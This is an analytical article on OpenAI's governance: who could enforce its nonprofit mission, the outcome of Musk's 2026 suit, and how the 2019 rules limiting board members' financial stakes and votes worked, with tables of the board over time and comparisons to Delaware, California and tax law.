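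Investors might also have had a claim under the implied covenant if they could show the mission was a pretext. They could have argued that anyone who agrees to put a mission ahead of profit assumes the directors will invoke it honestly. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, wrote afterward that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. That reason relates to the board's duty to the charity, even if the board misjudged the situation. Investors would have needed evidence of bad faith, and none is public.

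Under section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement, departing employees who held units also lost all of them, including vested ones, unless they signed a general release of claims against the company and its other members within 60 days. The clause does not name the manager or the nonprofit's directors, but the company could decide whether the form of the release was acceptable. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not do so if someone did not sign a separation agreement.

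### Who could enforce the duty to the mission

OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the law generally does not let members of the public sue a charity's board for neglecting its mission. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general can protect the nonprofit's assets and make its directors perform their duties, and California's may act to protect charitable assets held in California. Delaware, rather than California, handles questions about the nonprofit's internal affairs, such as the makeup of its board.

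In January 2024, Aprill and colleagues doubted that this supervision would achieve much, because Delaware regulates nonprofits lightly and regulators have limited budgets. But in the 2025 recapitalization, both attorneys general obtained concessions that went further than these doubts suggested, including on the directors' duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, but on safety and security matters, OpenAI Group PBC's directors must consider only the mission.

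The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction. They did not ask a court to decide whether the board had breached its duties since 2019. Not For Private Gain argues that their authority over the business depends on the nonprofit controlling it. They can supervise the nonprofit's directors, but if a public benefit corporation's board chooses profit over purpose, they have no direct authority over it unless it commits a crime.

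A fellow director is better placed to notice a breach but may lack the right to sue. In Delaware, only a charity's members, not its directors as such, can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the corporation's behalf. At most Delaware charities, the members and directors are the same people. But OpenAI's bylaws and certificate conflict over whether it has any members, and a dissenting director would first have had to settle that conflict. Under the bylaws, directors who left the board would also have ceased to be members, so it is doubtful that those who left after the November 2023 dispute could have brought a derivative suit. Aprill and colleagues leave open whether they could, and note that a Delaware court could take the rare step of authorizing someone else to sue.

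If the mission-first clause was a term of the partnership agreement, investors, as limited partners, could arguably have sued the general partner for ignoring it, a contractual right that outsiders lacked. But section 6.4 might have excluded such claims, and most investors had little financial reason to bring them. Not every investor was solely interested in profit, though, since the early ones included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation.

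Giving money outright to a Delaware charitable corporation does not create a trust. The corporation must use the money for its charitable purposes, but the donor normally cannot sue if it does not. A donor who imposed specific terms, however, might have created a charitable trust and acquired a right to enforce it. Musk's case depended on that exception.

### Musk's suit

Musk first asked the California Attorney General for "relator" status, which would have let him sue on the public's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), the Attorney General refused that status to Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, in a decision served on 14 April 2025. Musk therefore had to rely on his own position as a donor.

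Whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust remained in dispute. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question a "toss-up", Law360 reported. She found his early emails with OpenAI's founders "highly suggestive" but insufficient to show that he was likely to win, and refused to block the restructuring. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money had come without conditions, so Musk had no trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public (2026). Law360 puts the donations at more than $44 million, while International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives $38 million, paid through an intermediary.

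The case depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed the federal case in August 2024, so the cutoff was August 2021. International Business Times gives cutoffs of August 2022 and November 2021 for his two other claims. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had established the for-profit business in 2019. It also maintained in an April 2025 court filing that the capped-profit structure was still in place. Before trial, the judge twice declined to decide the timing herself, because the parties disputed the facts.

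On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late on both charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly profited. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict form had eight questions, starting with the time limit. Because the jurors found the claims late, they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees.

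The verdict therefore does not settle whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether the partnership was consistent with the mission, or whether directors followed the 2019 rules. Witnesses testified about directors' stakes and Altman's interests, but the jury made no finding on either. The jury also had no occasion to assess the attorneys general's work, because *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) had excluded California's memorandum and Delaware's letter of non-objection from the trial.

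The jury was advisory, so the judge formally made the decision. She accepted the verdict in court and told the parties there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). She adopted it in a written order on 20 May. An appeals court would review her decision rather than the jury's. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" on appeal (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

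Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, but other claims in the case were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026, she had not done so and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI appealed that summer in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets. In July, the judge appointed a mediator for the parties' remaining disputes, including claims without a final judgment. A settlement could therefore end the case before an appeals court considers whether a donor like Musk can enforce OpenAI's mission.

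## The rule that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake

In its 2019 announcement of OpenAI LP, OpenAI wrote that "only a minority of board members" could hold "financial stakes in the partnership at one time". The limit was meant to address the risk that directors who stood to profit would vote in their own interest, even though the contract put the mission ahead of profit. A second rule barred directors with stakes from certain votes.

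The rule meant that fewer than half of the directors could hold a financial stake. The limit is two on a board of six, three on a board of eight and four on a board of nine. A board of eight with four stake-holding directors would break the rule, because exactly half is not a minority.

The limit depends on the size of the board, so the board can breach it when directors without stakes leave. Suppose four of nine directors hold stakes, which the rule allows. If three of the others resign, four of the remaining six hold stakes, which is a majority. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether a director would then have to sell or resign, how quickly, or whether the board's decisions in the meantime would be valid.

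### The board from March 2019 to November 2023

Most of the dates below come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. The last column covers only the people named in that row.

| Date | Change | Directors | Most stake-holders allowed | Stakes in the partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI lists Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis | 8 | 3 | Brockman; probably Sutskever; Altman, Hoffman and Karnofsky depend on the definition; none known for the rest |
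| By the end of 2020 | Zilis appears in the tax return in place of Sue Yoon | 8 | 3 | None known |
| 3 May 2021 | Will Hurd joins | 9 | 4 | None known |
| 8 September 2021 | Helen Toner joins | 9 or 10 | 4 | None known |
| Autumn 2021 | Karnofsky leaves | 9 | 4 | Unknown, through his wife |
| January or March 2023 | Hoffman leaves | 8 | 3 | His foundation invested; personal stake unknown |
| March 2023 | Zilis leaves | 7 | 3 | None known |
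| 13 July 2023 | Hurd leaves | 6 | 2 | None known |
| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman, then Brockman | 4 | 1 | Brockman; Altman indirectly |
| Late November 2023 | Larry Summers and Bret Taylor join D'Angelo; Sutskever, McCauley and Toner leave | 3 | 1 | Probably Sutskever; none known for the rest |

The first row is uncertain because sources disagree about who was a director. OpenAI's announcement of the partnership named Zilis, but its new homepage that day still listed Yoon instead. OpenAI's tax return for 2019 also lists Yoon and omits Zilis, and Yoon's LinkedIn profile gives November 2019 as her departure date. If the announcement was wrong about Zilis, the board still had eight members, of whom at most three could hold a financial stake; if both women were directors, it had nine members and the limit was four.

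Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023. One of them, Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, announced his departure on 3 March. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Greylock was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and that Hoffman had co-founded Inflection AI, which worked on similar technology. According to NECN, he wrote that he had begun to wonder if his seat on a charity's board might look like a source of "differential economic advancement". He added that OpenAI and its board had so far been careful to avoid conflicts.

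People familiar with the matter gave a different account in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023). They said Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant that he do so, while Hoffman played down his role at Inflection. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond. Both accounts could be true, since Altman could have insisted because of the same conflicts. Neither account involves Hoffman's interest in OpenAI LP, the only kind of interest the minority rule limited.

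Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left later in March. No reason is public, though Loeber mentions speculation about her ties to Musk. Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left on 13 July after entering the 2024 presidential race, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported. OpenAI replaced none of the three before November, although Semafor's sources said Altman had been trying to add directors.

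After the board removed Altman and Brockman, it consisted of Sutskever and three people who did not work for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). The next changeover took several days. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board and what the company needs* (MacLellan, 2023) described the board of D'Angelo, Summers and Taylor on 28 November, and Toner (2023) announced her official resignation the next evening.

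### Who held stakes in 2019 and 2023

There is strong evidence that Brockman held a stake when OpenAI announced the partnership in 2019. He testified at the 2026 trial that he received his stake in 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). He still had a stake when he testified, and nothing suggests that he gave it up in between.

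The best clue in OpenAI's filings to whether Sutskever held a stake is in the *2020 California Statements*, which an OpenAI executive signed under penalty of perjury. OpenAI told California that the nonprofit's officers and "a minority of its directors" held "direct or indirect interests" in the partnership. In its federal return for the same year, OpenAI listed three directors who were also officers: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. If the statement covered every officer, Sutskever held some kind of interest in 2020. He probably held a direct one, because he was a senior employee and OpenAI had set up the partnership partly to offer employees equity.

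This is hard to reconcile with one answer in the federal return. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether anyone on its list of directors, officers and highly paid staff, which included Brockman, had taken part in an equity-based compensation arrangement that year. OpenAI may have regarded interests it had granted earlier as property people already owned, rather than as part of their pay for 2020. The return doesn't explain the answer, so it could also be a mistake.

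Assuming that both men held direct stakes throughout, the board of March 2019 had two directors with stakes and could have had one more. The board of November 2023 also had two, but that was the limit for a board of six. If Altman had held a direct stake too, half the directors would have had stakes, which is not a minority.

OpenAI could have solved that problem by adding one director without a stake, since three of seven is a minority. In 2022, when the board had nine directors, OpenAI could have given Altman a stake and still had room for one more director with a stake. By this count, the minority rule began to prevent Altman from holding equity only when Hurd left in July 2023.

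### What counted as a financial stake

These totals depend on the meaning of "financial stake", a term OpenAI did not define. The table shows how the count grows as the definition widens. Each row includes everyone in the rows above who was still on the board.

| Definition of a stake | March 2019 (limit of 3) | November 2023 (limit of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A director's own direct holding | 2: Brockman and Sutskever | 2: Brockman and Sutskever |
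| Also an interest through an investment fund | Up to 3, with Altman | 3, with Altman |
| Also a spouse's equity | Up to 4, with Karnofsky | 3 |
| Also a charitable foundation's investment | Up to 5, with Hoffman | 3 |

Altman held no equity directly, but his small interest through an investment fund matters most because counting it would have put the November 2023 board over the limit. It is reasonable to ignore such interests, since an investor in a fund usually cannot decide what the fund buys or sells and may gain very little from any one company. But OpenAI told California that only a minority of directors held "direct or indirect interests". If the rule had the same scope, the six-person board broke it from July 2023, unless Altman's interest was small enough for an exception that OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI is not known to have treated that board as being in breach, so it probably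 did not count interests held through funds.

In 2019, OpenAI named Hoffman's charitable foundation among the partnership's investors, but not Hoffman himself. Press reports that he had "invested" in OpenAI since 2015 do not establish a personal stake, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell. A charitable foundation generally cannot pass its returns to its founder, so the investment should not have made Hoffman richer. If he helped run the foundation, however, he also had a duty to look after its assets, and his duties to the two charities could have conflicted even if he had no prospect of personal gain. The natural reading of a rule about directors who "hold" stakes would still not count him as one of them.

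A spouse's equity is harder to exclude when counting directors with a financial stake. Karnofsky, the founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic. OpenAI's tax returns do not show whether she held equity in the partnership while he was a director. If she did, some of it could also have been his under California law, which generally treats property that either spouse earns during a marriage as belonging to both. Even without that law, couples usually share the benefit of such an asset.

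According to Loeber, Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict over his wife's role at Anthropic. The minority rule did not cover this reason or the one Hoffman gave for leaving. An interest in Anthropic did not count toward the limit because it was not a stake in OpenAI LP.

The rule's wording would also allow a promise of equity. A director who expects a stake after a funding round does not yet "hold" one, but already has a reason to want the round to succeed. A signed contract for a future grant is arguably an interest in the partnership's returns, while an informal understanding is not. A definition that covered promises, options and unvested equity would have closed most of this gap.

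### Directors without a stake were not always independent

A director with no stake in OpenAI LP could still work for its chief executive, receive fees from it, or own a business that depended on it. Charities report a separate count of independent directors on their federal tax returns, based mainly on employment, pay and certain transactions with the charity. A director who receives a reasonable fee for serving on the board can still count as independent.

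In its return for 2020, OpenAI reported eight voting directors, four of them independent, so the board had no independent majority by this measure. Five of the eight were not employees, which means OpenAI did not count one of them as independent. That was most likely Zilis, because the nonprofit paid her $200,000 that year for an average of ten hours a week, which was probably more than a fee for attending board meetings.

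In its return for 2022, OpenAI reported six independent directors out of nine, the same as the number who were not employees. Two of the six, Zilis and Hurd, each received $75,000 that year from organizations related to the nonprofit, a category that included the partnership. In 2021, according to figures on ProPublica, related organizations paid Zilis $100,000 and Hurd $67,433, and paid nothing to the other directors who were not employees. A fixed fee creates less of a conflict than equity because it does not rise with profits, but it can still make a director reluctant to risk losing the seat.

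D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and was developing Poe, a chat platform that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with its products. Loeber considers this conflict more direct than Hoffman's and argues that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began work on Poe. The comparison seems fair, since Hoffman's conflicts arose partly from companies his firm had invested in, while D'Angelo ran Quora himself. However, Poe did not count toward the limit on directors with financial stakes, and there is no public evidence that it affected D'Angelo's votes.

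Loeber also questions the independence of Toner and McCauley, who both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI. This objection is weaker because a shared view of AI risk might lead two directors to vote together, but it gives neither a financial interest in the outcome.

California has a similar rule, but it concerns pay instead of ownership. Under section 5227 of its Corporations Code, no more than 49 percent of a charity's directors can be "interested persons". The term covers anyone the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months, not counting reasonable director's fees, and that person's close relatives. For boards of up to 50 people, this limit allows the same number of directors as OpenAI's, such as three on a board of eight or two on a board of six.

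Section 5227 governs charities incorporated in California, so its limit did not apply to the board of OpenAI Inc., a Delaware corporation. The limit might have made little difference even if it had applied. The statute refers to payment "by the corporation", and in 2022 all the directors' reported pay came from related organizations. On a literal reading, none of the nine directors, including the chief executive, was an interested person. A court might still have counted that pay, since the nonprofit controlled the businesses that paid its directors.

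Unlike OpenAI's announcement, the California rule explicitly covers relatives and lets a court enlarge the board or remove directors to correct a violation.

### Stakes worth billions

Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion and that he had never invested his own money in OpenAI. The stake made him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). At the $852 billion valuation that came up during his testimony, $30 billion is about 3.5 percent of the company. The same share would have been worth roughly $3 billion at the November 2023 valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. That is only a rough estimate of what he held then, because his percentage may have changed and the earlier interests had capped returns.

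Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman why he had not given most of this money to the nonprofit, and confronted him with a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman replied that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission", and that when he received the stake there was no sign OpenAI would ever succeed financially. The journal entry is evidence that he was thinking about money before the partnership existed, but it does not establish that money decided any of his votes as a director.

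His point about 2018 also shows a weakness in the rule. It limited only the number of directors with a stake, so Brockman counted as one whether his stake was worth nothing or $30 billion. OpenAI could have complied in both 2019 and 2023, even though far more money was at risk in each decision by 2023.

Limiting the number of directors with a financial stake suits a board in some ways. Each director has one vote regardless of wealth, so two directors with stakes on a board of six cannot outvote the other four if everyone attends. The limit is also easy to check, whereas one based on value would have required OpenAI to estimate the worth of capped interests in a private company after every funding round.

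The restriction on voting was important because the minority rule alone did not guarantee that directors without stakes would make the decision. Boards sometimes act without every member present. On a board of eight, the rule allowed at most three directors with stakes, but if only a bare quorum of five attended, those three could have won an ordinary vote against the other two. With a bare quorum on a board of six, two directors with stakes would have needed at least one other vote.

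Directors also influence each other before they vote, and here the directors who were also employees had an advantage. In its 2022 return, OpenAI reported that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever each worked an average of five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for related organizations, while the six other directors each averaged three hours a week for the nonprofit. Those six would have learned much of what they knew about the business from executives, including Brockman, who had a great deal to gain from its growth. Limiting the number of directors with stakes could not have fixed that. The nonprofit would have needed its own staff or outside advisers, or a rule that executives with large stakes leave the board.

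### The independence requirements set in 2025

In its memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General required a majority of the directors on the board of OpenAI Group PBC to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or a member of management, and the board must also determine that the director has "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment".

This test is broader than the 2019 rule because it can cover interests in customers, suppliers and competitors. A director in Hoffman's or D'Angelo's position might fail it without owning any part of OpenAI. It is also less definite, because any financial stake counted under the 2019 rule, at least in principle, whereas the memorandum does not exclude directors who own the corporation's stock. The board could therefore decide that a particular holding does not compromise a director's judgment.

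Not For Private Gain objects that the corporation's board decides which of its own members are independent. It argues that OpenAI already describes some directors as independent despite their relationships with the company through other entities, and it wants the attorneys general to examine these decisions. Boards of listed US companies also judge their own members' independence, but stock exchange rules automatically disqualify directors for certain payments and family ties. The memorandum automatically disqualifies only employees and management.

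The 2019 limit applied to the nonprofit's directors, while the independent majority required in 2025 applies to the corporation's board. Most directors serve on both boards, so the nonprofit's board will usually have an independent majority too, but the memorandum does not require one or limit how many of the nonprofit's directors can own stock in the corporation.

The memorandum has other safeguards against divided loyalties. Only independent directors can sit on the corporation's audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees. OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, although the memorandum does not set out their contents. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each.

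The chair of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee cannot be a director of the corporation, but can observe all of the corporation's board and committee meetings and receives the information its board regularly gets. Directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board owe no duty to the corporation's shareholders, although the memorandum would not bar them from owning its shares.

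## Which directors could vote when investors and the mission conflicted

Under the second 2019 rule, only directors without a financial stake in OpenAI LP could vote on "decisions where the interests of limited partners and OpenAI Nonprofit's mission may conflict". OpenAI gave one example in its announcement, "any decisions about making payouts to investors and employees". Brockman, who had a stake, could therefore vote on the nonprofit's educational programs, which did not affect investors, but not on whether the partnership should distribute cash to its partners.

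Payouts are a clear case of conflict because money the partnership gives to its partners is no longer available for research. A director with a stake would receive part of that money. The rule barred such a director from voting on the payout, even if he planned to vote against it.

The restriction applied even to possible conflicts, because the wording was "may conflict". It covered only directors with stakes in the partnership and, like the minority rule, left unclear whether indirect interests counted. The main example is Altman, who confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If that counted as a stake, he could not vote on payouts either.

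### Gaps in the announcement

OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a conflict existed. It might have been the chairman, but in March 2019 that was Brockman, who held a stake. It might also have been the full board. With all eight directors present, a motion to declare a conflict would need five votes, so three directors with stakes and one colleague could defeat it. The three could then vote on the underlying decision. It would have been safer to let the directors without stakes or an outside lawyer decide whether there was a conflict.

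The rule covered voting but not discussion. A director with a financial stake could apparently propose a payout, argue for it, answer questions and stay in the room while the others voted. The same director could also have negotiated the deal as an executive before it reached the board.

The exclusion's legal force is also uncertain. Section 141(d) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a certificate of incorporation to give some directors more or less voting power than others. OpenAI's 2015 certificate contains no such clause, and neither do the published quotations from the 2020 version. If the exclusion appeared only in the partnership agreement or a board policy, a vote that breached it might still have counted under corporate law. An investor or the nonprofit could then have complained of a broken promise, but undoing the decision might have been harder.

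The board could act in writing only with every director's consent, so a director with a stake would either in effect vote by signing or block the decision by refusing. To avoid this, the board would have needed a meeting or a committee of the other directors.

### A payout vote on a board of eight

Suppose three of eight directors hold stakes and the board is considering a payout. The quorum is five, and a majority of those present must approve.

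| Treatment of the three stake-holding directors | Quorum | Votes needed if all eight come to the meeting | Fewest votes that could approve the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| They vote, as if there were no exclusion | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 |
| They stay without voting and count toward the quorum | 5 of 8 | All 5 of the others | 3 |
| They leave, and the quorum stays at five | All 5 of the others | 3 of 5 | 3 |
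| A committee of the other five decides | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 |

If the three stay in the room but don't vote, the effect is the same as voting against the payout, because the majority depends on how many directors are present. The other five must all agree, so a 4–1 vote in favor would fail. If the three leave, a 4–1 or 3–2 vote in favor succeeds, but the board cannot act if any of the five is absent.

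A committee of the five directors avoids both problems. Section 141(c)(2) lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, and a majority of the committee's members is normally a quorum. The committee could also act in writing if all five signed. But two directors could approve a payout if only three attended the meeting, unless the board set a higher quorum.

If every director were present and none were excluded, three directors who wanted a payout would need two more votes. With the exclusion, at least three of the five directors without stakes would have to approve it at a full meeting. That is only one more vote from directors without stakes, but it means a majority of them must support the payout.

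The exclusion also fits the minority rule. When a board of six, eight or nine members has the largest permitted number of stake-holding directors, the others are exactly enough for a quorum, so they can decide without the stake-holding directors if they all attend. They could not do so if the board broke the minority rule. A board of six with three stake-holding directors, for example, would have only three others but need four for a quorum.

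### Delaware's safe harbor for conflicted deals

Delaware corporations already had a statute on conflicts, section 144, which applies when a corporation deals with one of its directors or with a business in which a director holds office or has a financial interest. Under the version in force from 2019 to 2023 (*Del. Code 8, § 144*), a deal was not void or voidable solely because of that interest if informed directors without an interest approved it, informed stockholders approved it, or it was fair to the corporation. The interested director could attend and vote, and the corporation could count the vote.

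*Finding Safe Harbor* (Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler, 2020) argues that the legislature meant section 144 only to rescue interested deals that the common law had made automatically voidable, and that the section did nothing more. On this reading, compliance did not entitle directors to the business judgment rule, the presumption under which courts defer to informed and loyal decisions. Some courts and practitioners had read the section more broadly. On the narrower reading, OpenAI's directors could satisfy section 144 and still face a claim that they had been disloyal.

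The 2019 rule was stricter in that it took away the interested director's vote, but looser in that the announcement did not require directors with stakes to disclose anything or the others to find the decision fair. Five directors without stakes could approve a payout and comply with the exclusion without knowing how much their colleagues would receive.

Delaware expanded the safe harbor in 2025, and courts now cannot award damages or other remedies against a director because of an interest in a deal if a majority of the disinterested directors in office approve it. On the board of eight, that majority is three of the five directors without stakes, regardless of how many attend. The approving directors must know the material facts, including the interested director's part in the negotiations, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee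 of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

The amended section also defines a disinterested director as one with no interest or relationship, including family and employment ties, that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. That test could exclude directors whom OpenAI's rule might allow to vote, such as one whose spouse holds equity or an employee who depends on the chief executive. But applying it requires a judgment about each deal, while a direct stake in the partnership is easy to identify.

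The amendments took effect on 25 March 2025 and cover earlier transactions, but not court cases pending on or before 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Musk's federal case had been pending since August 2024, so the new protection did not apply to it. OpenAI's directors could invoke the protection in a later case, even for decisions made in 2019. It would not stop a court from hearing a claim that the approval violated the corporation's certificate or bylaws, so it could still matter whether the voting exclusion was written into those documents.

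### The tax presumption and voluntary abstention

Section 4958 of the federal tax code penalizes insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. An insider owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if he does not correct it in time. Under Treasury regulations, a payment is presumed reasonable if people with no conflict approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable payments, and promptly record their reasons. The IRS can rebut the presumption with contrary evidence.

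These regulations cover some points that OpenAI left open. A conflicted director may meet the decision-makers only to answer questions, and must leave before the debate and the vote. Anyone who works under the person receiving the money also has a conflict. Sutskever, for example, could not have helped approve Altman's pay, whether or not he held a stake.

But the tax rules probably did not cover most of the partnership's payouts. They treat a benefit provided by a partnership as provided by the charity if the charity holds more than half of the profits or capital, and OpenAI Inc. apparently held less. Payments that used the partnership only as an intermediary could still count. The 2019 rule covered payouts to every partner, however small the nonprofit's share, but did not require comparing amounts or keeping records.

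Directors can also abstain voluntarily. According to Local News Matters (2026), Shivon Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests in Helion, a fusion energy company, and did not vote when the board considered a supply agreement with it. The minority rule and the voting exclusion did not cover interests in Helion, so abstention addressed a conflict outside those rules. But when abstention is voluntary, a director who sees no conflict, or does not want to lose a close vote, can still vote. The 2019 rule removed that choice for directors with stakes in OpenAI LP.

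### The Microsoft agreements

Decisions about Microsoft's investments are the most important ones the exclusion might have covered. Directors with stakes could gain from these investments, since more money and wider commercial use would make their stakes more valuable.

The 2023 agreement is the clearest case of a conflict between investors and the mission. Microsoft invested $10 billion and obtained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. According to a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, reported by California Insider, Microsoft's $92 billion target return would rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft received it. Four 20 percent increases alone would bring the target to about $191 billion if OpenAI had paid nothing toward it by then. Because the nonprofit was to receive what remained above the investors' caps, a higher target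 for Microsoft left less for the charity. Under the 2019 announcement's wording, it is hard to see how the decision to make this agreement could fall outside the exclusion.

The table shows how many directors could have voted on each agreement if the exclusion applied. The widest definition includes interests held through funds, a spouse's equity and a charitable foundation's investment.

| Agreement | Directors in office | Eligible if only direct stakes count | Eligible on the widest definition | Votes on the public record |
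|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, $1 billion | 8 | 6 | 3 | None known |
| March 2021, up to $2 billion | 8 | 6 | 3 | None known |
| January 2023, $10 billion | 8 or 9 | 6 or 7 | 5 | Zilis, in favor |

These counts assume Sutskever held a direct stake, which he probably did, though this is not certain. Under the widest definition, the eligible directors in 2019 and 2021 would have been two short of the five needed for a quorum, and the board would also have broken the minority rule. This is another reason to think OpenAI used a narrower definition.

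OpenAI's lawyer drew attention to Zilis's vote because Musk described the 2023 agreement as the moment the other founders "stole the charity". Zilis had worked for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. She had no known stake in OpenAI LP, so she was free to vote, but her relationship with Musk was a possible conflict of another kind. In July 2022, she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins when a news outlet was about to report it. She testified that the board considered whether she should stay on and decided she could.

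Zilis also testified that she joined the board in 2020, which makes it more likely that Sue Yoon held the eighth seat when the board considered the first Microsoft agreement.

Hoffman's conflict was different because he sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, as Fortune reported. Section 144 expressly covers deals between two corporations that share a director, so it applied to the 2019 and 2021 agreements. OpenAI's voting exclusion applied to him only if his foundation's investment counted as his own stake, so he could have been free to vote even though he owed duties to Microsoft. Whether he voted or abstained is not publicly known.

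Apart from the testimony about Zilis's vote, no minutes, written consents or recusals for the three agreements are known to be public, though they may exist among the hundreds of trial exhibits or in OpenAI's own files. It is therefore unclear whether Brockman and Sutskever voted, or whether the board treated any of the agreements as a conflict. OpenAI has not announced any board recusals, according to Filonov's article for the investment site Oninvest about *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of criticisms of the company. That is weak evidence about these votes, because boards often record recusals without announcing them.

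The expert evidence did not settle the matter either. Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified about customary nonprofit practice on contracts, affiliates and the independence of directors, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lead lawyer also questioned him about the Microsoft partnership, Courthouse News reports. OpenAI called three experts of its own, according to Local News Matters. The jury decided the case on timing, so it did not have to choose between the two sides' experts. In the March 2025 ruling, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had also rejected a claim of self-dealing by OpenAI's directors at that stage, because neither Musk nor Zilis was then involved in OpenAI.

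### Employee share sales

OpenAI also allowed employees to sell some of their interests to outside investors. Whether a sale counted as a payout depends on who provided the money. If the partnership had bought back the interests with its own cash, that would have been a direct payment to employees, and the exclusion would clearly have applied. In a sale to an outside investor, the buyer pays and the partnership's cash does not change.

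Even so, an outside sale could fall under the rule's general wording. The price depends on what buyers expect OpenAI to earn, so sellers benefit from decisions that make the business look more profitable before the sale closes. A director who planned to sell would have had a personal reason to avoid a delay, a safety dispute or anything else that might alarm buyers.

OpenAI was arranging such a sale in autumn 2023. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the employees' letter supporting Altman that November would have been more persuasive if the employees had not stood to gain from selling their interests. The same concern would apply to a director with interests to sell. No known public record shows whether the board voted on the sale, which directors took part, or whether any director planned to sell.

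### How many decisions the rule covered

The main objection to the exclusion is that almost every major commercial decision could trigger it. OpenAI LP needed revenue to pay for research, and most ways of earning it carried some risk to the mission. Releasing a product early might increase returns but leave less time for safety testing. A large computing contract might speed up research but make the business more dependent on one supplier. Choosing or removing a chief executive, as in the vote to remove Altman, could also affect investors and the mission differently.

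On that reading, Brockman and Sutskever could not have voted on most of the questions they knew best. Those decisions would have fallen to the part-time directors, who knew the business less well. Repeated disputes over who could vote might also have delayed urgent decisions.

A narrower reading would keep the board workable by applying the exclusion only to payouts and similar transfers of value to partners, such as a higher cap or a buyback. Payouts are the only example OpenAI gave, which supports this reading. Almost any business decision can affect profits, and OpenAI presumably did not appoint its chief scientist to the board only to stop him from voting on research and safety.

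The wording, however, supports a broader reading than payouts alone. OpenAI wrote "including" before the payout example, which normally means the rule covers other decisions too, and the word "may" does not require an actual conflict. Limiting the rule to payouts would also leave out some of the greatest dangers to the mission. Raising more money can offset the effects of a payout, while a permanent license or an unsafe release may be impossible to undo.

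A workable middle position would bar directors with financial stakes from voting when a decision offers partners a substantial gain and could harm the mission in a specific way. They could vote on an office lease, but not on a higher return for Microsoft, because that would reduce what the nonprofit can receive. They could not vote on a product release if there were serious unresolved safety concerns, but strong expected sales alone would not exclude them. OpenAI has not published such a rule.

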